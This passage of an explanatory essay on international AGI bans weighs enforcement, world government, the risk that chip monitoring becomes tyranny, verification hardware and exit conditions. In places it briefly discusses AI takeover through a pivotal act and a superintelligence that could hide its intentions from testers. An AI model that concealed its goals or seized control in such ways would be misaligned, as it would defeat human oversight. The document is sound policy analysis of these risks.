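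Craig's other worry is harder to answer. He argues that Deudney's system of mutual restraints would in practice be an American-led order, which countries such as Russia and China would reject. Sharing control with China may remove China's objection, but India or Russia could reasonably see the result as an order run by two foreign powers.

Agreement on AGI is easier in one respect than agreement on nuclear weapons. Stalin had good reason to want a bomb in 1946, because he knew that it would work and that he could control it. Leaders who believed they could not control a superintelligence would have no use for one, so a treaty on AGI depends on persuading governments that they could not control theirs.

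### Does a long ban need a world government?

Critics of an indefinite pause compare the problem of enforcing it to that of tax havens. Most governments would be better off if every country charged investors a reasonable rate of tax, but a country that charges less attracts money from the others, so tax havens survive despite repeated efforts to end them. The reward for breaking a ban on AGI could be far greater. If AI can do the work of people, the country that builds it first might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. The critics conclude that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join, though they admit that this conclusion is uncertain.

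Suppose a country produces 1% of the world's output, and AGI would let it produce as much as everybody else put together. It would gain 98 times its present economy. If the enforcer caught it first, the most it could lose in money is its present economy. A government that cared only about expected wealth would therefore cheat unless the chance of being caught was above about 99% (98/99). The Joint Chiefs considered roughly that level of assurance too low.

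The result changes if the government believes that AGI is dangerous. Suppose its leaders put a 10% chance on the project killing everyone, and regard that as a thousand times worse than losing their whole economy. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 98, or about 88 times the value of their economy, and the expected harm is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 times. They would not want an AGI even if they were sure of getting away with building it. Most of the disagreement about world government is therefore about what governments will come to believe. A fairly weak authority might be enough if they all feared AGI, but if even a few remained confident that they could control it, only near-certain detection would stop them.

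The comparison with tax havens also has some weaknesses. A country that cuts its taxes breaks no law and needs nobody's help, but a rival AGI project would, for now, need thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Tax havens have also never faced a threat of bombing. And governments have made some progress on tax, with more than 130 countries agreeing in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15% for large companies. But in January 2025 the United States declared that the deal had no force there, which supports the critics, because the United States was powerful enough to back out safely.

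Scher and colleagues agree with the critics that voluntary restraint by a few countries would not last. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. A long ban therefore needs a way to bind countries that do not want it. The question is whether that requires a general government or only an authority over AI.

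### The case for an authority with one purpose

Countries already let international bodies overrule them on narrow subjects. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits apply even to countries that voted against them. Hardly anybody calls this a world government. The power to revise technical limits does not make an international body a world government, at least when the subject is narrow and countries can leave.

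Under the draft, the regime would have no power to tax, because the council's members pay the budget. It would have no army, and it would leave the punishment of individuals to national agencies. Craig reports an argument by Deudney that also fits this case well. States built up much of their power to fight other states. A worldwide authority would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the powers that make a state dangerous.

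The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) goes further and compares the agreement to a wartime alliance, which ends when the danger passes. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight the Japanese invasion, and Athens and Sparta put aside their rivalry to fight Persia. None of these partners had to merge into one state. Neither did the United States and its allies in the Second World War, even though the war took more than 40% of American GDP each year at its peak.

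These examples show that enemies can cooperate for a few years against a threat they all recognise. They are weaker evidence that a ban could last decades. The Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan surrendered. The ability to build an AGI would persist, and the coalition would have to hold together against a danger that its own success kept out of sight. The MIRI team admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the threat from AI is not a hostile state and may be less clear, but it expects the threat to become clearer with time.

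On balance, the single-purpose reply seems right about the start of a ban. An authority that counted chips in a few thousand buildings and approved large training runs would be much more powerful than the IAEA, but most people would notice it about as much as they notice the IAEA now.

### Would one purpose stay one purpose?

The authority would gain influence as computing spread, even if nobody changed its purpose. Hospitals, banks and armies increasingly rely on AI chips. If the authority could cap chip production and switch chips off remotely, it could affect almost any industry without passing a law about it.

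The regime's power over other countries would also extend beyond AI. The draft requires permission to sell even ordinary advanced chips to countries outside the treaty, and it counts a chip as advanced if it is made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Manufacturers introduced that technology around 2011, so the definition covers the processors in nearly all current phones and personal computers. A country that stayed out might therefore have trouble getting any modern electronics, which would give it a strong reason to join and never leave.

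The limits would also have to fall over time, because better methods would make smaller and smaller machines dangerous. The technical body could lower them without an amendment, since the treaty's purpose would not have changed. An authority over AI would eventually have to choose between watching more and more people and letting the ban fail.

The power the US Constitution gives Congress to regulate trade between the states shows how a narrow power can grow in this way. In 1942, in *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Supreme Court ruled that this power let the government limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because wheat grown at home affects the national market. Congress could reach that farm without a new purpose because the economy had become so connected that almost everything affected trade between the states. Computing may connect people's lives even more closely.

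A treaty could guard against this with a fixed lower limit, for example by barring the authority from inspecting anything weaker than one H100 unless every member ratifies a change. This would keep the authority away from most private computers and give smaller countries a veto over lowering the limit. But once a single chip below the limit was enough for dangerous training, the inspectors could no longer prevent it. The drafters would have to decide in advance whether to risk a much more powerful authority or an end to the ban. The MIRI draft leaves that decision to the council.

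Restrictions on research would delay the choice, perhaps for a long time, and chips altered so that they could not train an AGI might avoid it. Without either, the regime would probably start with authority over a few companies and end up with power over almost everybody who owns a computer. By then it would meet most of the six tests for everyone outside the United States and China, even if it did nothing except prevent AGI.

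### What had governments agreed to by late 2026?

At the beginning of December 2026, governments were far from agreeing to such a regime. After a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. No reported commitment from either meeting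 would let one country's inspectors into the other's data centres.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the Prime Minister's Office (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks come closest to inspection, but checking whether a company's model is safe is very different from searching a country for hidden chips. A principle of human control also does not forbid people from building an AGI they believe they can control.

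MIRI has sketched how two rivals might reach its proposed treaty in stages. In the first, they would promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and start tracking the chips within their own borders. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. The incident channel between the United States and China resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but the two countries have not agreed to give notice of training runs.

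The most intrusive inspections under discussion are domestic. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside American AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and even then the bill would give China no way to check on those companies and the United States no new information about laboratories in China.

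## Could the monitoring itself become a tyranny?

An authority with power over almost everyone who owns a computer could become dangerous even if its founders meant well. The economist Bryan Caplan explains why in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of life to change how people behave. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones did not last long, but Caplan thinks they could have. He also thinks a totalitarian world government would be much harder to dislodge.

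### Why might a worldwide tyranny last?

Only military defeat removed the Nazis from power. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions of their people starved. Their regimes became milder afterwards because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan attributes this mainly to contact with freer countries, where officials could see that people were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea does, but then it falls behind its rivals, and they may eventually become strong enough to overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to overthrow it and no freer countries for its officials to compare it with.

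Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would appear within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and at 25% if it fell to one. He was especially worried that exaggerated fears of doom would persuade people to unite the world. But he accepted that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that anyone who finished his chapter afraid for their own future was taking it too seriously.

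One critic of an indefinite AI pause thinks a long pause would need a world government, and that this government would plausibly have to be a global police state. Even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade, because the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. The harm might also outlast the pause. Long after German reunification, people in the former East were still more likely than those in the West to vote for socialist politicians, and distrust learned under a police state could last as long.

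The MIRI draft partly addresses this concern by restricting chip production, but enforcing it also requires policing research. The critic would accept a police state to stop a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thinks the evidence for such a catastrophe is still too abstract.

Another critic doubts that governments could set up an effective global pause, and argues that if they did, the institutions enforcing it would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. Permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the ban might only replace one existential catastrophe with another.

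Bostrom gives a similar warning about his own High-tech Panopticon. A government that builds such a system, even if it leaves it mostly unused, has created what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could simply switch it on. He also calls a world government a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. Bostrom doesn't think these dangers settle the matter, since building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might prevent others from building a worse one in a panic.

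### How could inspectors of chips become rulers of people?

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change to become stable. Inspecting data centres achieves very little of this, but the tools of a stricter monitoring regime could be misused. A program that scans AI requests for forbidden research could search for political dissent instead if somebody changed its instructions. Officials could also threaten to switch off a country's chips remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to control chips and finds that the main objection to remote switches is political, because many states would refuse to give anyone so much leverage.

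Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a tyranny last longer. After Stalin's death, the Soviet government could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to such a regime is private doubters inside the ruling party, whom ordinary surveillance does little to expose. This is a good reason not to treat every camera in a data centre as a step towards tyranny. Scanning what people ask AI models is more worrying, because officials might tell a chatbot about doubts they would never mention to a colleague.

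An authority over computing could also expand its remit, as the last section described. Caplan argues that a world environmental agency would do the same. If it had enough power to do its job, it would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because so much of the economy affects the environment.

The danger of tyranny is greatest if the enforcer is exempt from its own ban. After a pivotal act, the enforcer has an AGI, and only a rival AGI, which the ban forbids, could seriously challenge it. Caplan thought it very unlikely that whoever first made a breakthrough in AI could keep a monopoly long enough to dominate the world, but a pivotal act is an attempt to secure that monopoly.

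Caplan quotes a passage from George Orwell's *1984* that lists four ways a ruling group can lose power. The table compares them under a treaty and after a pivotal act, assuming the AGI obeys its owner.

| How rulers lose power | Under the MIRI draft | After a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders conquer them | The United States and China remain armed rivals | No country can defeat the AGI's owner |
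| Misrule drives the people to revolt | A revolt can still succeed if soldiers refuse to fire | Machines can replace soldiers who might refuse |
| A strong and discontented middle group forms | Officials, companies and smaller states can organise | AI can do most of the work that gives officials their power |
| The rulers lose the will to govern | Leaders die or leave office, and their successors may change course | The AGI can go on carrying out a dead owner's orders |

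The draft leaves all four routes open, at least at first. Countries would also keep their different political systems, so officials in a repressive one could still see how people live elsewhere. But the two leading powers would check each other only on AI, and neither would have much reason to object if the other used the monitoring to oppress its own citizens. Caplan warns that a world divided among a few totalitarian states could be almost as stable as a single one.

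### Would a race concentrate power even more?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, such as tracking researchers and gathering chips into central sites. They reply that the present race is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A ban would prevent this and give governments time to decide who should have such power.

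This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a company to succeed in controlling a superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do so. If developers fail, the race ends in catastrophe rather than tyranny, so the reply matters most in the cases that Scher and colleagues consider less likely. Some critics of a pause also expect AI to improve gradually, with many competing systems and no single winner. The ban would only postpone the concentration of power unless governments used the extra time well.

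The reply counts against a pivotal act, because the owners of the only AGI would be the same sort of small, unaccountable group. Even if they did not yet have a superintelligence, they could overpower every government that tried to keep its chips, and the ban would then protect them from competitors.

Some supporters of a pause argue instead that states would abandon it before they accepted totalitarian control. They find it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to the High-tech Panopticon, or letting another country impose it on them. Even if an indefinite ban could survive only under totalitarianism, they think the ban would probably end.

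The argument that states would drop the ban if it became oppressive seems right about a sudden demand for total surveillance. It is less reassuring about small extensions of monitoring over several decades, especially if states that leave the treaty must give up their chips. About a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, whose governments might welcome the new powers. If states would abandon an oppressive ban, it also provides less protection against AI, so its supporters can't assume both that it will last and that states will always be free to end it.

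None of this helps after a pivotal act, because other states never agreed to the ban and have no power to end it. Defenders of pivotal acts argue instead that human rulers use prison and terror because they have no better way to stop people, whereas an AGI might make it impossible to build another AGI and leave everyone otherwise free. A well-meaning owner might well choose this, but nothing would force a different owner to do the same or stop the original owner from changing their mind.

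### Which safeguards would work?

Bostrom proposes what he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the surveillance system could operate, and officials would see only the details they needed, with names removed where possible. This would stop a single official or government from looking through people's recordings at will. It would not help if the parties colluded, or if one of them seized the original recordings. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to building such a system but leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

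*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a "hash" of all the data passing through, a short code that changes if the data changes and that in practice can't be used to recover the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random and demand the matching data, which the owner would send to a separate secure facility. Computers there would compare it with the work the owner declared, without showing it to the inspectors. If the owner had misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much data the centre handles.

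The owner can check the device too. A piece of glass splits the light signal that carries the hashes, so the owner gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Neither side has to trust a chip that the other side made.

The design would stop foreign inspectors from stealing trade secrets or reading private conversations. But the owner would have to keep the original data, including what customers wrote to AI models, for as long as the agreement requires. Customers could therefore have less privacy from their own government, which could seize the archive. The method would also work equally well for enforcing an oppressive rule, since it only checks that the owner's declarations are true. People would still have to search the building for hidden cables and look for undeclared data centres elsewhere. In 2026 the device existed only as a design, although Cankaya and colleagues thought a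 small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

A more ambitious plan would have the chips enforce the rules themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes David Dalrymple's original version. His chips would follow rules that many governments had agreed on and would report nothing. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so nobody could later remove the privacy protections.

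In theory, this is the best way to stop the monitors' remit from growing. But the ban's limits have to become stricter as methods improve, so somebody must be able to change the rules. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a change needs approval from enough parties named in advance, and that change may alter the procedure for approving later ones. A group with enough votes could therefore weaken the procedure and then change the rules however it liked. Everyone would also have to trust that the chips had no hidden way to spy on their users.

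As with any altered chip, somebody would still have to watch the factories and the older chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects intelligence agencies to keep searching for violations. The chips are years away. Ansari rates them as needing more research and cites an estimate for on-chip metering, a related technology in which a chip counts its own operations. Metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years would pass before enough of the world's chips had it.

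Another safeguard is to divide the keys among several governments. A large training run, or an order to switch off chips, would need cryptographic signatures from several of them, much as some nuclear launch procedures need two people. Suppose there are five keyholders, and over some period each has an independent 10% chance of coming under the control of someone who would abuse the system. With a single key, the risk of abuse is 10%. If three of the five must sign, it is under 1%. If all five must sign, it is 0.001%, but any one of them can then block a genuine emergency shutdown. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or being out of reach, the shutdown fails 41% of the time.

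Requiring three of five keyholders to agree looks like a sensible compromise, but only if the keyholders are independent. Close allies might all make the same bad decision, and someone has to choose the five. Ansari calls shared control of training runs speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or decided what should happen when a keyholder doesn't answer. Shared keys also could not restrain the owner of the only AGI, who could seize the keys or make chips that don't need them.

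Narrow legal limits are much easier to introduce. A treaty could forbid inspectors from passing on anything unrelated to AI, and courts could reject evidence that inspectors had obtained in other ways. This would stop open misuse where judges are independent, but it would do little where they are not, or against a gradual reinterpretation of what counts as AI research. Scher and colleagues already expect that their research restrictions may have to expand to new kinds of AI.

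Finally, somebody could inspect the enforcer. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would inspect each other, so neither could easily use the ban as cover for building its own AGI in secret. They might still agree to break the rules together, which is a reason to give other countries' inspectors access too. Physical inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as fully ready.

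But inspection works only if somebody can act on the results. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That is a sensible standard for a treaty, because its members can respond with sanctions or by leaving. But such evidence would be useless against an AGI's owner whom no government could punish.

The safeguards that would protect privacy best are the least developed, so a ban that began soon would have to start with more intrusive monitoring, by foreign inspectors inside the buildings. Governments would then need a reason to give up that access when better technology arrived. The technical literature gives little help with this problem. When Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans, they considered only whether the technology would work and left out legal problems and threats to sovereignty.

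### When is the risk of tyranny worth taking?

Suppose monitoring reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by *c* but increases the chance of a lasting tyranny by *t*, and that the tyranny would be *k* times as bad as the catastrophe. Counting the catastrophe as a harm of 1, monitoring prevents an expected harm of *c* and causes an expected harm of *kt*, so it is worthwhile if *c* > *kt*.

In the table, *c* is based on the assumption that monitoring halves the risk of catastrophe. The value of *t* is the chance that monitoring leads to a single world state, multiplied by 25%, Caplan's figure for the chance that such a state becomes totalitarian and lasts. His figure is a guess and covers 1,000 years, so the results are only illustrative.

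| Catastrophe risk without monitoring | Chance that monitoring leads to a world state | *c* (percentage points) | *t* (percentage points) | *k* | *k·t* | Is monitoring worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | No |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | No |
| 10% | 100% | 5 | 25 | 1 | 25 | No |
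| 90% | 100% | 45 | 25 | 1 | 25 | Yes |

The answer depends most on how dangerous AI is, so much of the argument about tyranny is an argument about that danger. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% should accept monitoring even if it is certain to produce a world state, while someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject monitoring even if it probably wouldn't produce one. With *k* = 1, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept monitoring only if the chance of a world state is below 20%.

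The value of *k* is a moral question, and it could outweigh everything else. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make *k* greater than 1. But people can survive a tyranny and perhaps one day overthrow it. Cambodia's totalitarian regime killed a larger share of its people than any other, yet three quarters were still alive after three years. Anyone who expects eventual recovery should probably choose a *k* well below 1.

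If Scher and colleagues are right about the race, *t* could be negative. Suppose that without a ban there is a 20% chance that a few people gain control of a superintelligence, and a 25% chance that they would then become tyrants. The race then carries a 5% risk of tyranny. A ban that halved this risk would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, enough to cancel the added risk in the table's second row. A larger reduction would make *t* negative, and the people who feared tyranny most would then have the strongest reason to support the ban.

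For a pivotal act, *t* is probably much larger. If the act raised the chance of a lasting tyranny by 15 percentage points, someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% should reject it at *k* = 1, because even perfect monitoring could not raise *c* above 10. Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is nearly certain, could still accept the act. The 10% estimate that Scher and colleagues use to argue for their treaty therefore gives much weaker support to a pivotal act.

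The formula leaves out several harms. A long ban would delay medicines and wealth that more capable AI might provide. Even without tyranny, inspectors would invade some people's privacy and suspect innocent researchers, and enforcing the ban might cause a war. Tyranny could also make an AI catastrophe more likely. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Engineers who noticed something wrong with the enforcer's AGI might keep quiet for the same reason.

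Governments can also choose how much monitoring to do. Suppose that inspecting large data centres reduces the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and adds 0.2 points to the risk of tyranny, while scanning everybody's AI requests reduces the risk of catastrophe by another 0.5 points and adds 1 point to the risk of tyranny. At *k* = 1, the two measures together pass the test easily, by 4.5 to 1.2, but the scanning does more harm than good. Somebody with these estimates should support the inspections and oppose the scanning, even though the ban would be more likely to fail without it.

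## Does the ban have to be permanent?

Governments could also limit the harm from monitoring by ending it. A ban can last forever, for a fixed term, or until the world meets an exit condition, a state in which governments could safely lift the ban.

Many supporters of a ban want it to end once certain conditions are met. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a pause until people know how to build powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

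Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a few writers would never allow AI beyond a certain level. Even a treaty with such a ban could end, because international law lets the parties to any treaty cancel it if they all agree. But if the treaty had no exit clause, a country usually could not leave on its own.

Finke recommends a fixed term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the ban by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances a country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

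A fixed term, such as five years, is attractive mainly because nobody can dispute whether it has ended. But developers who expected the ban to lapse would use the term to prepare for a race afterward. A fixed term can also become permanent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

### What would make it safe to lift the ban?

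Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending their agreement:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to give AI the right goals.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous AI.
- A single AI project, monitored by the whole world, proceeds with due caution.

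Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues allow for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

There is little precedent for writing such conditions into a treaty. Finke looked at eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified what achievement would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

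It would also be hard to tell whether the world had met the conditions. In an experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none found a way to do so in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A superintelligence that hid its intentions would be much harder to test, and a mistake might be irreversible.

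AI systems might shorten the wait by doing the alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones are more dangerous to use. AI systems have since become much better at research, but the first real test of a plan for aligning a superintelligence might come when it is too late to fix the plan.

Yudkowsky hopes people would use the time to make some humans much more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment. One researcher working on human enhancement thinks genetic changes to embryos are quite likely to work within a couple of decades. If the children then needed 25 years to grow up and train, the ban would have to last about 45 years before they could start work.

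The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity works out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Another philosopher, William MacAskill, has suggested that this might take a million years. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, a ban would need a yearly risk of failure of about one in ten million. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and reflect afterwards, so his proposal depends on rival projects already being kept in check and does not explain how monitoring for them could end.

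### Would the monitoring end too?

Even if researchers learn to build a safe AGI, people could still build an unsafe one, perhaps more cheaply, since they could skip the safety work. If a thousand groups could build an AGI and 99% of them used the safe method, ten would not. Somebody might also use a method for making an AGI obedient to build one that obeyed a murderer. Solving alignment would therefore remove the reason to ban every AGI but not the reason to look for dangerous ones.

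The same problem affects most of the other exits.

| Exit | What could end | What would still need watching |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know how to build a safe AGI | The ban on safe AGIs | Anyone who ignores the safe method or gives an AGI harmful goals |
| The world has one cautious AI project | The ban on that project | The project itself, and everybody outside it |
| Some people become much more intelligent | Nothing until they find a solution | The same as before, plus any of them who might build an AGI |
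| Humanity finishes a long reflection | The ban on whatever it has decided to build | Anyone who rejects the decision |
| A fixed term runs out | The whole regime | Nothing officially, even if AGI is still dangerous |
| An aligned superintelligence takes control | Inspections by humans | Rival projects, with the superintelligence doing the watching |
| Defences make a rival AGI harmless | The ban and its inspections | Attacks |

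Scher and colleagues implicitly accept this. Their conditions for lifting the ban include controls on misuse and proliferation, which would probably involve some of the same inspections. One supporter of a moratorium says that oversight of any AI that cannot be rigorously proven safe should last forever.

Monitoring might at least become less intrusive once people could legally use a safe AGI. They would have less reason to build another, and inspectors could use AGIs of their own to find those who tried. But as methods improved, a dangerous project would need less and less hardware. Inspectors might also have to distinguish permitted AGI projects from banned ones, which requires knowing more about what each computer is doing than checking whether anyone is building an AGI at all.

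In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, people hand over control to their AIs once they are certain that the AIs are fully aligned. That would end the need for human inspectors, but people might no longer be able to reverse the decision if it was a mistake.

### Could a temporary ban become permanent by accident?

One critic of an indefinite pause estimates a 10% to 50% chance that governments will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. The critic's main reason is that safety is hard to prove. If an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, developers may need decades, or perhaps centuries, to prove it safe. A government that demanded proof would then extend the ban by default.

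The critic also compares earlier moratoria. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, and the United States ended its 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research after three years. But many countries still ban human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear power. It then decided to give up nuclear power altogether and closed its last reactors in 2023.

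The German case is weaker evidence than it looks. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and its government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima, so the moratorium helped to restore an older policy. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, another of the critic's examples, did lead to a lasting ban on tests above ground in 1963, but only after the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium in 1961. A ban on AGI would also cost people far more in lost earnings than a ban on cloning does, so there would be more pressure to lift it.

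Those in charge might still have reasons to keep the ban. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could refuse to relax the limits if the other seemed likely to benefit more. After a pivotal act, the enforcer alone would judge whether the exit condition had been met, and it would lose its monopoly on AGI by lifting the ban. A regime that had become oppressive might also outlast the danger that justified it.

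Never lifting the ban could be dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But it gives a chance of more than 50% that without AI, humanity will be dead or in severe decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. If that second risk were the same every year, it would reach 20% after about 32 years. A longer ban would then add more risk than it could remove, if severe decline were as bad as extinction. The review says these other dangers will probably take a few generations to become critical, which makes a ban of a few decades look better and a permanent one look worse.

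### What happens to the unused computing power?

A ban on large training runs does not by itself stop people from making chips. When the ban ends, developers can use all the computing power that accumulated during it, which researchers call a compute overhang. AI might then improve in one sudden jump, leaving little time to find and correct problems in weaker systems.

Ending a temporary ban could cause a very large jump in the size of training runs. The biggest runs have already passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. If the computing power available to developers grew 2.5-fold a year during a five-year ban, it would increase about 98-fold. The largest possible run would then go from 10^24 to about 10^28 FLOP on the day the ban ended, even without better methods.

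Governments could avoid this by raising the limit in steps, for example tenfold a year, which would take four years to reach 10^28. Finke also expects gradual increases. But developers would have the strongest reason to cheat while the limit was rising, so the inspections would have to work until the last step.

Unused computing power is also a danger while the ban is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two rival countries that freeze their AI while computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. After two years of compliance, it would need 5.7 months because it would have more chips. In the model, voluntary cooperation is worthwhile only while the other side would have at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating, a condition that fails after about 19 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes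 cooperation impossible from the start. Halving it extends cooperation to almost 32 months, which is still shorter than the five years that Plan A's full pause is supposed to last.

These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits and do not predict when a real treaty would fail. The response time shrinks because computing power grows, so in the model a firm cap on the number and quality of chips would stop the decline. The MIRI draft allows such a cap. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so people could keep using today's AI, but this makes both cheating and a sudden end to the ban more dangerous.

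### Is a ban worth having if it will eventually fail?

Most participants in the 2023 debate thought that any pause would be temporary. *Pause For Thought* estimates that drastic limits on computing power could delay AI from about 2040 to 2070 at the latest. David Manheim, a participant, replied to the sceptics that most treaties do some good even if they don't achieve all their aims.

A delay is useful if people spend it making AI safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a scenario in which AI development without a pause has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. It assumes that an extra year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. If the ban then collapsed, the race that followed would have to be about 2.8 times as dangerous at every stage to cancel the benefit. The figures are assumptions,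 but they show why a temporary ban can be worthwhile.

Plan A warns of that later race and favors developing superintelligence under a working agreement over waiting until the agreement breaks down and countries rush to build it. One author estimates a 35% to 40% chance that such a deal will collapse or be badly weakened within five years. Plan A therefore lets AI improve under supervision, in the hope that better AI will help with alignment before the deal fails.

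People who prefer a complete halt answer that Plan A creates the danger it is meant to control. Its regulators would have to judge correctly whether each more capable AI was safe. A halt has a much simpler rule and is harder to get wrong. Waiting makes sense if one expects the regulators to fail before the agreement does.

### Could defences replace the ban?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology, without giving more power to central authorities. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (2025). It covers physical protection, medicine, computer security, and ways for people to tell truth from manipulation.

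Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Pocket devices detect it in the air, buildings filter it out, and hospitals can soon make a vaccine from a published recipe. About 60% of people follow their devices' instructions to wear masks or stay at home, and the disease dies out within two months. People share their devices' readings in encrypted form. This is also a kind of monitoring, but it detects viruses and does not require information about what anyone is building.

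The example also shows the limits of such defences. If people who follow the advice stop spreading the virus completely, 60% compliance is enough only when each infected person would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others. If each person infected with an engineered virus would otherwise infect ten others despite the filters, more than 90% of people would have to follow the advice.

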